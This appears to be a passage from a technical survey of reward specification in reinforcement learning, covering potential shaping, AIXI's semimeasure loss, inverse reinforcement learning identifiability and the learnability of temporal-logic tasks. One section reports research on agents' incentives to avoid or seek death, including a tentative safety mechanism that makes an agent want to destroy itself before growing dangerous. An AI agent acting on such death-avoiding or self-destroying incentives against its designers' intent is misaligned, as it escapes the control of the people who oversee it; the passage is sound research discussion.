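Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, relate constant shifts to potential shaping. If every state has the potential c/(γ − 1), shaping adds exactly c to every reward. But shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies in every environment only if terminal states have a potential of 0, a condition that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets out. This is because shaping subtracts each state's potential when the agent leaves it, and the agent never leaves a terminal state. The final step must therefore add c/(1 − γ) instead of c. For the robot, with c = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is a bonus of 10, the discounted value of receiving 1 at that step and every later step.

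The condition on terminal states is easy to overlook because the rule for utilities is so familiar. The abstract of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), which established the theorem on potential shaping, lists the "positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory" among the changes that preserve the best policy. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) states as a general remark that adding a constant b never changes the best policy. Its derivation adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every action, which is correct only if the agent goes on receiving b forever. Müller and Kudenko point out that the condition on terminal states is missing.

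In a maze where the episode ends at the goal, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and γ = 0.9. If b is added to every reward, an agent next to the goal gets a return of 1 + b for entering and 10b for wandering forever, so it stays out if b is greater than 1/9. A negative b doesn't change the optimal policy in this maze, because it only penalizes each extra step.

Even a shift that preserves the ranking can affect learning. In a grid world with a single reward in the far corner, Sun and colleagues found that Q-learning succeeded much faster when they subtracted a constant from every reward. The learner's value estimates start near 0, which is too high once the rewards are lower. Each action it tries then looks worse than those it hasn't tried, so it explores. Adding a positive constant has the opposite effect, and the researchers used this to make agents more cautious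 when learning from a fixed set of recorded data.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

A learned reward function can also have the wrong constant even if nobody added one. In a common training method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm fits rewards that give the preferred clips higher totals. If the two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so no number of such comparisons can determine the constant.

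In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each reward turns the −1 into +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal. In their experiments on grid worlds with episodes of varying length, the standard method performed catastrophically without a correction. They suspect this problem is one reason researchers often make all episodes equally long. Equal lengths make the constant harmless during training, but the constant matters again if someone reuses the learned rewards in a task that the agent can end early.

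Knox and colleagues propose instead that people prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour. A constant that changes the best behaviour also changes these choices, so the comparisons carry information about the constant. The model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely in tasks they know little about.

### AIXI and its missing probability

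In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more initial weight. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It updates the weights by Bayes's rule and plans with the weighted mixture. AIXI can therefore learn any computable environment, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that it is not itself computable.

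AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output percepts, and some of them stop producing output because they halt or loop forever. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so the mixture has to include them. Suppose a hypothesis gives probability 0.5 to one percept, 0.3 to another and 0.2 to no percept. Its probabilities for the next percept then sum to 0.8. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that may sum to less than 1, and the missing 0.2 is the semimeasure loss.

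Allowing total probability to be less than 1, as semimeasures do, makes a universal predictor possible. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that the semimeasures an algorithm can approximate from below include universal ones. For any other semimeasure in the class, a universal one gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The drawback of allowing this shortfall is that adding a constant to every reward no longer raises the value of every policy equally.

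### Death as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. Formally, an agent is a policy that responds to its latest percept, so it cannot act again if no percept arrives. The paper proves that every policy would have the same value if the agent entered a permanent state with a reward of 0 instead of receiving nothing. Death therefore has a fixed value of 0, like the end of the robot's episode, although no designer chose that number.

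Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, as in the usual range from 0 to 1, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They describe this as the result of shifting the range to between −1 and 0, but the proof requires every reward to be strictly below 0, since an agent that could receive 0 forever would be indifferent between living and dying.

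These two theorems concern certain death, but an agent with positive rewards may still accept a risk of death. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If step t has weight 1/2ᵗ, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky one has a value of ⅔. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards lowers these values to 0.4 and about 0.47. The agent now prefers the risky action, even though both rewards are still positive.

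The results also depend on the definition of value. The original definition of infinite-horizon AIXI in effect counts only histories that never end. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes an environment in which one action earns a reward of 1 and then ends the interaction. The original definition gives this reward no weight, so an agent that follows it does not maximise expected reward. Martin and colleagues use a later definition, which counts rewards received before the interaction ends.

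#### An agent that learns from having survived

AIXI does not know its environment. In a safe environment, its estimated probability of death tends to zero. In a risky environment, AIXI compares the true hypothesis with a safe version that makes the same predictions but rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's belief in the true hypothesis relative to the safe one never rises, and falls whenever AIXI survives a step that carried some risk.

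For example, suppose an agent starts with equal belief in two hypotheses that are identical except that one includes a 10% chance of death at each step. After the agent survives 20 steps, the odds on the risky hypothesis are 0.9²⁰ to 1, so its probability is about 11%. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from that. AIXI's estimate of its probability of death tends to zero along the path it actually follows, whatever the true risk. The proof relies on AIXI's particular weighting of hypotheses and does not cover every Bayesian agent.

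AIXI need not conclude that it would survive other actions. Suppose one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. With rewards between 0 and 1, AIXI never jumps. Its experience then fits both hypotheses, that jumping is fatal and that jumping is harmless, so its relative belief in the two never changes.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest a safety mechanism based on negative rewards. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it became dangerously intelligent, and nobody would have to specify a forbidden level of capability. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that a safe means of self-destruction would be hard to design. The mechanism also requires death to keep its value of 0. If the agent's model represents death as a state with its own reward, and a designer shifts that reward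 along with the others, the shift does not make the agent prefer death.

### General utility functions for AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function over histories, so they have to decide what an incomplete prediction is worth. One option is to accept the death interpretation and assign a utility to every finite and endless history. They prove that each semimeasure then corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over these histories, in which the loss after a history is the probability that it ends there. Because the distribution's total probability is 1, adding a constant to every utility, including those of histories that end early, changes no choice, just as rewarding the robot after its exit restored the ranking.

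The other option is to interpret the loss as ignorance, meaning that the hypothesis makes no prediction about part of what may happen. A semimeasure ν then stands for a whole set of probability distributions, namely all those that give each event at least the probability that ν gives it. To evaluate a policy, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value to probabilities that do not add up in the usual way. For a bounded utility function u it equals

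the minimum of E_p[u] over all distributions p in the set.

The agent thus assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation of the history. If the two predicted percepts, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, lead to utilities of 10 and 4, and the worst continuation has a utility of 1, the Choquet integral is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.4. Adding a constant to every utility also raises the utility of the worst continuation by that constant, so the integral rises by the same amount and the agent's choices again stay the same.

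If the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted sum of rewards equals AIXI's usual value. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. In the example of the safe and risky actions, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the two interpretations give different results. A third option, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, is to rescale the remaining predictions so that they sum to 1.

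| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of the safe policy | Value of the risky policy | Increase if c is added to every reward (safe, risky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | ⅔ | c, c/3 |
| Worst possible continuation | 1 | 4/3 | c, c |
| Rescaled predictions | 1 | 2 | c, c |

The choice of interpretation also changes the result about negative rewards. With rewards between −1 and 0, death is the best possible outcome, but the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 at every step. An agent that uses the Choquet integral would therefore have no reason to seek situations in which its hypotheses stop making predictions.

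The mathematics of AIXI does not require the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth's blog post about the paper, calls the interpretation insufficiently justified. A program may stop producing output because of a loop in its code rather than any danger to the agent. AIXI could also predict the destruction of its hardware as an endless series of blank observations, with no missing probability.

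The Choquet integral has a technical advantage over the death interpretation. If an algorithm can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function and the relevant probabilities from below, it can also approximate the value of a policy from below. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a better-founded way to rescale the predictions instead.

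## From observed behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward function an agent is maximising from its policy and the environment in which it acts. Biologists have used it to study animal behaviour, and engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. An engineer who only wants a machine to copy a demonstration can accept any reward function that leads to the same behaviour, but someone who wants to know what a person prefers needs one that also represents those preferences.

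Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They called the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that many different reward functions make the observed policy optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of 0 everywhere is one of them, because every policy is optimal for it. Ng and Russell's algorithms choose the reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. This heuristic gives a definite answer, but the data do not support that answer over the alternatives.

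### Three assumptions about the demonstrator

To infer rewards from behaviour, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the policy of the observed agent (the demonstrator) depends on its rewards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Three models are common:

- An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q.
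- A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). It makes fewer mistakes the higher β is.
- An entropy-maximising demonstrator maximises its expected return plus a bonus, weighted by a number α, for the randomness of its choice at each step.

The Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising models differ in whether the agent allows for its own later mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational traveller chooses a route as if they will make no mistakes along the way. An entropy-maximising traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because the faster route leaves little room for error.

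### Potential shaping

Some changes to the rewards have no effect on any of these demonstrators. The best known is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 and which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over the first n steps of a history that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

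Each bracket subtracts what the one before it added, so only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. With finitely many states and γ below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the return of every infinite history from s₀ falls by exactly Φ(s₀). The Q-value of every action in a state s therefore falls by Φ(s), so the differences between actions don't change.

Shaping can make a reward function appear to describe a different goal. The clinic's delivery robot receives a reward of 6 for handing over the parcel, with γ = ½. Suppose the landing has a potential of 12 and every other state has a potential of 0. The reward for reaching the landing is now 6, and the reward for handing over the parcel is −6. The expected return of taking the stairs is 6 − ½ × 6 = 3, as before, and the returns of the lift and of staying are still 2 and 1. The robot still hands the parcel over, because each step of waiting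 on the landing would also give a reward of −6, but the new rewards might suggest that its goal is to reach the landing and keep the parcel.

### Which rewards are indistinguishable

Redistribution, a second change that leaves behaviour the same, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average fixed. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping, redistribution and combinations of the two are the only such changes for two of the three demonstrators, the Boltzmann-rational one and the entropy-maximising one. Since neither change affects the ranking of policies, an observer with unlimited data and a correct model can recover the demonstrator's whole ranking in that environment.

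An optimal demonstrator reveals less. Choose any number ψ(s) for each state, and then choose rewards such that the average of

R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)

over the possible next states s′ equals ψ(s) if the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and is lower otherwise. Every reward function that one can build in this way fits the observed policy. The reward function of 0s and −1s that makes any policy optimal is one of them, with ψ equal to 0 everywhere. The actions that the demonstrator avoids may be worse by any amount, so the observer learns the best policies but not the ranking of the rest. The only exception is an environment with one state and two actions.

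Even this result assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Under that assumption, the all-zero reward function fits only a demonstrator that takes every possible action. If a demonstrator may leave out some optimal actions, its behaviour does not determine which policies are best.

Occasional mistakes therefore help the observer infer the robot's rewards. The expected returns of taking the stairs, taking the lift and staying are 3, 2 and 1 with Ines's rewards, and 3, 1 and 2 with Karl's. An optimal robot takes the stairs in both cases, so the observer can't tell which rewards it has. A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 and Ines's rewards takes the stairs 67% of the time, takes the lift 24% of the time and stays 9% of the time. With Karl's rewards, it takes the lift 9% of the time and stays 24% of the time. The frequencies also show how much better one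 action is than another, because the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities is β times the difference in their Q-values.

### Inferred rewards in a new environment

Suppose the clinic replaces its lift with one that never jams but opens at random on the east landing or the west landing, each with probability ½. The reward function R₁ gives the robot 1 on either landing, while R₂ gives it 2 on the east landing and 0 on the west. Both give it 1.2 for taking the stairs. The lift is worth 1 on average under both functions, so an optimal robot takes the stairs in either case. A robot that makes mistakes also takes the lift equally often under R₁ and R₂, so we can't tell which function it has, however long we watch it.

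After a repair, the lift opens on the east landing nine times in ten. Under R₁ the lift is still worth 1, so the robot should keep using the stairs. Under R₂ the lift is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the robot should switch to it. An observer who inferred R₁ when the true reward function was R₂ would have predicted the robot's behaviour perfectly before the repair but wrongly afterwards.

A much smaller repair can have the same effect. Rewards of 12 for the east landing and −10 for the other also average 1. If the lift opens on the east landing 51% of the time, its expected reward is 0.51 × 12 − 0.49 × 10 = 1.22, which is more than the reward for the stairs. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ at all between the two environments, the inferred rewards are no longer guaranteed to have the right best policy. They also measure the distance between reward functions on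 a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank policies the same way. Whatever the observed behaviour, some pairs of reward functions that fit it are at a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in the new environment.

The theorem covers all reward functions, including those with huge gains and losses that cancel out. Prior knowledge about the rewards can limit the error. If the observer knows that both landings have rewards between 0 and 2, the lift can become better than the stairs only when it opens on the east landing more than 60% of the time.

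Skalse and Abate also consider rewards that depend only on the state and the action, so there is nothing to redistribute between results. This helps only if the true rewards have this form, and shaping can bring the problem back. Suppose the east landing has a potential of 2 and γ = ½. The lift's reward can rise only by the average amount, ½ × ½ × 2 = 0.5, while leaving the east landing reduces the reward by 2 one step later. These changes cancel at the old probabilities. After the repair, the expected discounted reduction is ½ × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, but the increase is still 0.5, so the lift looks 0.4 worse than it is.

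A change in the discount factor causes a similar failure. Suppose the robot can go straight to an office or stop at the pharmacy on the way, and the pharmacy has a potential of 100. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds 90 for entering the pharmacy and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. Discounted by that step, the loss is 90, so the two cancel. With the same shaped rewards and γ = 0.89, the discounted loss is only 89, so the robot gains 1 by stopping at the pharmacy. A larger potential would produce a larger error. Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee fails for any two different discount factors, unless the agent's actions don't affect the next state.

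### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

An observer may also misjudge how the demonstrator chooses. For an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality, the consequences depend on the mistake:

| The observer's mistake | Best policy | Ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value of β | Correct | Correct |
| Wrong pattern of errors, though the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Correct | Not guaranteed |
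| Wrong discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Wrong transition probabilities | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. If the true β is 1 and the observer assumes 2, the inferred differences in Q are half their true size. Similarly, an observer who assumes entropy maximisation can get α wrong and still recover the ranking.

The assumption of optimality rules out mistakes by the robot. If an observer believes that the robot takes only its best actions, and then sees it use the stairs, use the lift and stay at the dock, the observer must conclude that all three are equally good.

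Mistaking an entropy-maximising demonstrator for a Boltzmann-rational one can even reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between a room with a single task worth 1 and a room with ten ways of idling, each worth 0. With α = 1 and no discounting, the entropy of choosing at random among the ten equal options adds ln 10, about 2.3, to the value of the second room. The demonstrator therefore enters that room 79% of the time. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that idling earns more than the task.

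The proof for a wrong discount factor relies on the ambiguity that shaping creates. Suppose two demonstrators both use γ = 0.89, and their rewards differ only by shaping for that discount factor. They behave identically, so an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 infers the same rewards for both. But their reward functions can have different best policies at γ = 0.9, and then the inferred rewards are wrong for at least one of them. The observer cannot guarantee an error below half the maximum distance, however small the mistake in γ.

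This is awkward in practice because, as Skalse and Abate note, researchers usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. They also cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, so no single discount factor describes them.

Small errors in the observed policy can matter too. If two actions differ in Q by only 0.01 and β = 1, the demonstrator takes the better one 50.25% of the time, and an observer with a thousand observations could easily misjudge which one is better. Excluding reward functions with very small values does not solve this, because shaping can make the values large without changing the behaviour.

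These theorems describe what an observer can guarantee, and typical errors may be smaller. In 2021, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested inference with many models from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate report that these tests confirmed that a wrong model can lead to large errors, but also showed that the errors can shrink as the model improves. A more realistic model of people is therefore worth having, even without a guarantee that its remaining small mistakes will cause only small errors.

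### Simplicity and irrationality

A learning algorithm can choose between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour by preferring the simplest, such as "deliver the parcels" over a table of gains and losses that cancel. Skalse and Abate prove a limit to this approach. The algorithm receives the same data whichever reward function is the true one, so it has to return the same answer. A preference for simplicity therefore helps only if the true reward function is likely to be simple.

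Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a stronger negative result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Their observer does not know how the demonstrator plans. Let a planner p be any rule that turns reward functions into policies, however badly. The observer sees a policy π and looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. At least three pairs always fit:

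- a planner that follows π whatever the rewards are, with a reward of 0 everywhere;
- a perfect maximiser, with a reward of 1 for every action that π takes and 0 for all others, much as in Shah's construction;
- a perfect minimiser, with the same rewards multiplied by −1.

None of these three pairs is a sensible account of a person, but no pair that produces π, including the true one, can be much simpler. The complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Applying p to R gives π, so the shortest program for a pair can be shorter than the shortest program for π by at most a fixed amount. Each of the three pairs needs only the program for π and a few extra lines.

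The sign of the rewards is just as hard to determine. Given any pair of planner and reward function, we can reverse all the rewards and add a single instruction to the planner that reverses them back before it uses them, and the behaviour stays the same. A competent robot that aims for deliveries and a hopelessly incompetent one that aims for jams are therefore almost equally simple explanations of the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, such as what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot provide them.

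Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that simplicity might be sufficient after all. The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are simple, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible pair is more complex. Kokotajlo thought their argument would also count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and people still use simplicity as a guide to the laws even though that division also has degenerate versions, such as a "law" that dictates the whole of history.

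The reply is partly persuasive, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour may well contain a part that represents the person's goals. But the observer would still have to recognise that part, and the program's length doesn't help, because it is the same whether the observer calls the part a reward function or a component of a planner that ignores its rewards.

To supply the missing information, Rohin Shah and colleagues experimented in 2019 with learning the behavioural model and the rewards in separate steps. If the first step uses tasks whose rewards the observer already knows, the observer can recognise the demonstrator's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule this out, because the known rewards are evidence beyond the behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges.

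### What an observer can conclude

Some of the ambiguity is between reward functions that represent the same goal. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all lotteries over histories from any given starting state the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and a positive factor. If a goal is a preference over such lotteries and the discount factor stays fixed, the reward for reaching the landing and the reward for handing over the parcel represent the same goal, so there is no fact about which of the two the robot values.

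Because of the redistribution, R₁ and R₂ differ on whether arriving on the east landing is better than arriving on the west, and the robot's behaviour before the repair is no evidence either way. That behaviour does support the claim that the stairs are the robot's best option with this lift. If the robot makes mistakes of a known kind, an observer can also infer how much better the stairs are. But a claim about which landing the robot prefers, or what it will do after a repair, needs further evidence. The same holds for utilities that researchers fit to a language model's choices, if the options they offered did not separate the outcomes in question.

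Watching the demonstrator in more than one environment can provide such evidence. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that combining environments can reduce the ambiguity for entropy-maximising demonstrators. In the clinic, an observer who knows β for a Boltzmann-rational robot can infer from its choices before the repair that the lift is worth 0.2 less than the stairs. After the repair, the lift is still worth 0.2 less under R₁ but 0.6 more under R₂. The two measurements give two equations, which the observer can solve for the reward for each landing relative to the stairs. This works only if the robot's rewards and its way of making mistakes stay the same through the repair, and the observer knows both sets of probabilities.

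## From a task in temporal logic to a reward that can be learned

A designer can state a task in a formal language and let a program work out the rewards, instead of inferring a reward function from behaviour. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer systems. An LTL formula combines statements about the current state, such as "the robot is at the office", with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time, chiefly "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Every infinite history either satisfies or violates the formula, and the value of a policy is the probability that the history it produces satisfies the formula. A formula is therefore a utility function that assigns 1 to histories that satisfy it and 0 to those that violate it.

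Suppose builders have dug a pit in the clinic's ground floor. Two typical tasks for the delivery robot are "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the pit". The robot can complete the first task at any step, however late. However long it has avoided the pit, it could still enter it at the next step, so no finite number of steps is enough to complete the second task.

To turn a formula into rewards, a program first builds an automaton, a device with a fixed set of internal states that reads the history one step at a time. For the first task the states are "not yet" and "reached", and for the second they are "safe" and "fallen". As *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes, the designer usually then combines the automaton with the environment, so that each state records both where the robot is and how far the task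 has progressed. The designer attaches rewards to these combined states and runs a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. The automaton serves the same purpose as the counter that made "exactly one coffee" expressible by a Markov reward. Alur and colleagues report that many of these methods work well in experiments but differ in what can be proved about them.

### The right discount factor depends on the environment

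For "eventually reach the goal", the obvious reward is 1 when the robot first reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. If it arrives at step k, the discounted return is γᵏ, as Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. But the task values late and early arrivals equally.

Suppose a slow route always reaches the goal in 100 steps. A fast route takes one step but works only half the time, and otherwise leaves the robot stuck for good. The slow route is better for the task. With γ = 0.99, however, its expected return is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.366, while the fast route's is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. A discount factor of 0.999 ranks the routes correctly, but it ranks them wrongly again if the slow route takes 1,000 steps.

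| | Fast route | Slow route, 100 steps | Slow route, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the goal | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Return with γ = 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.366 | 0.00004 |
| Return with γ = 0.999 | 0.4995 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| Return with γ = 0.9999 | 0.49995 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

The 100-step route has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.993, and the 1,000-step route only if γ is above about 0.9993. If the slow route takes 100 steps but the fast one works 99% of the time, the threshold is about 0.9999. No value below 1 is high enough for every environment, and a learner is not given the probabilities in advance.

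A cleverer reward does not help. Alur and colleagues prove that, for some sets of states and actions, no reward with a fixed discount factor below 1 has the right best policies for "eventually reach the goal" under all transition probabilities. This holds even if the reward may depend on the whole history. Their proof amounts to a choice between two doors:

1. Suppose the first door always leads to the goal and the second leads to a waiting room with no exit. The reward must then give the first door a higher return, by some margin.
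2. Now suppose the first door very occasionally leads to a dead end, and the waiting room lets the robot out to the goal with a tiny probability at each step. If these probabilities are small enough, discounting makes the change in the returns smaller than the margin, so the first door still has the higher return.
3. But the second door now leads to the goal with certainty, if the robot waits long enough, and the first does not.

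The argument depends on discounting. Without it, the obvious reward works, as it did for "at least one coffee". A long-run average also works if the robot receives 1 at every step after it reaches the goal. With discounting, a weaker guarantee holds, which Alur and colleagues take from a 2020 paper by Alper Bozkurt and others. For each formula and each environment, the best policies under a certain scheme of discounted rewards are the right ones once the discount factor is above a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities.

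### Learning to a given accuracy

An exact translation is of little use to a learner that cannot find a good policy. The usual standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm must then return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms that meet this standard exist for discounted rewards and for rewards summed over a fixed number of steps.

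The answer for temporal logic is mostly negative. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a history satisfies it. "Carry the parcel for the first two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the pit" do not.

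Their proof uses a pair of environments that are hard to tell apart. Imagine the robot in a room with two levers. One opens a door to the goal and the other drops the robot into a cellar with no way out, but each lever works with probability p per pull and otherwise does nothing. The best policy is to keep pulling the right lever, which succeeds with certainty in the end. Until a lever works, the learner has no evidence about which is which. The probability that neither works in N pulls is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case any learner fails at least half the time in one of the two possible rooms, if the tolerance is below ½. To keep the probability of failure down to δ, it therefore needs

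N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this is about 160 samples if p is one in a hundred and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no number of samples is enough for every environment. This holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without going there first.

Yang and colleagues then extend the result to every formula that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. For each such formula, there is an infinite history that satisfies it, even though at every step the history could still have continued in a way that violates it, or the reverse. They relabel the states of the two environments so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to finding the right lever. When they ran several existing algorithms on an environment of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal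 policy rose steeply as p fell. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for tasks like "never enter the pit".

A deadline makes a task learnable, because 100 steps are enough to tell whether the agent has met the task "reach the goal within 100 steps". For this reason, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), uses finite-horizon tasks for practical methods. But choosing the deadline raises the same difficulty as choosing the discount factor, since a deadline of 99 steps makes the fast route the better one.

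### The same best policy, but only one goal that can be learned

Replacing the task with a discounted reward does not get around the theorem. Discounted rewards are PAC-learnable, and with a high enough discount factor their best policies can also be best for the task. But a learner returns a policy that is only nearly best for the reward, and such a policy may be among the worst for the task.

Suppose the robot has to choose a permanent parking spot beside the pit. The floor is firm at spot A, but at spot B it gives way with probability one in a million at each step. The robot receives 1 − γ for every step it spends outside the pit, so staying out forever gives a discounted return of exactly 1. Spot A is the best choice for the task "never enter the pit" and, at any discount factor, for this reward. With γ = 0.99, spot B has an expected return of 0.9999, so a learner with a tolerance of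 0.001 may choose either spot. But a robot at spot B eventually falls in with probability 1, so its probability of satisfying the task is 0. Testing spot B would probably not reveal the danger, because the floor holds for 10,000 steps in a row 99% of the time.

The robot can still have a non-negligible chance of entering the pit, even though the reward and the task have the same best policy here and the algorithm provably finds a nearly best policy for the reward.

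Raising γ to 0.999999 would lower the return of spot B to about ½, and the learner would have to detect this change. But the designer needs to know p to tell whether this γ is high enough, and a higher γ makes learning slower. Continuity, which also limited what discounted rewards can express, explains the slowdown. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that every continuous goal is PAC-learnable, because the learner can ignore everything beyond some horizon. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a tolerance of 0.01, that horizon is about 460 steps at γ = 0.99 and 4,600 at γ = 0.999. Bozkurt's scheme is therefore learnable at any fixed discount factors, although most of the formulas it approximates are not.

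Alur and colleagues show that the gap extends beyond this particular reward. They allow the translation to add states and actions, as long as each step in the new environment uses at most one step in the real one. No such translation into discounted rewards guarantees, in every environment, that policies close enough to optimal for the reward are also close to optimal for "never enter the pit". They leave open whether a translation without that limit could do better, but expect it would be hard to simulate.

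### What extra assumptions buy

PAC learning becomes possible again if the designer knows how quickly the environment shows its long-run behaviour. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, measure this by the recurrence time. This is the number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a robot following any fixed rule for choosing actions has entered a set of states it will never leave and visited each of them twice. Their algorithm builds a model of the environment and explores by treating any action it has rarely tried as if it led to success. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the recurrence time, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. In the room with the levers, the recurrence time is long when p is small, so rare events still require as many samples as before, but the designer now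 knows in advance how many.

A designer who knows only the smallest nonzero transition probability can use a formula from Perez and colleagues to calculate an upper bound on the recurrence time. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 600 billion steps.

Other researchers assume nothing about the probabilities and give up the bound on samples instead. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) settle a question that Alur and colleagues had left open by translating every LTL formula into a long-run average reward whose optimal policies are also optimal for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities. The reward depends on a memory of the automaton's state and every transition seen so far. It is 1 for each step that the robot keeps to a loop that satisfies the formula, as far as the record of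 transitions shows. To maximise the average, their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with increasing accuracy, using discount factors of ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on. With probability 1, the algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies, but there is no bound on how long this takes.

Palasamudram and colleagues get a similar guarantee for "eventually reach the goal" without rewards. At stage k, their algorithm uses 1/2ᵏ as its tolerance, its failure probability and its guess for the smallest transition probability. From some stage on, the guess is low enough and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. The failure probabilities of all later stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

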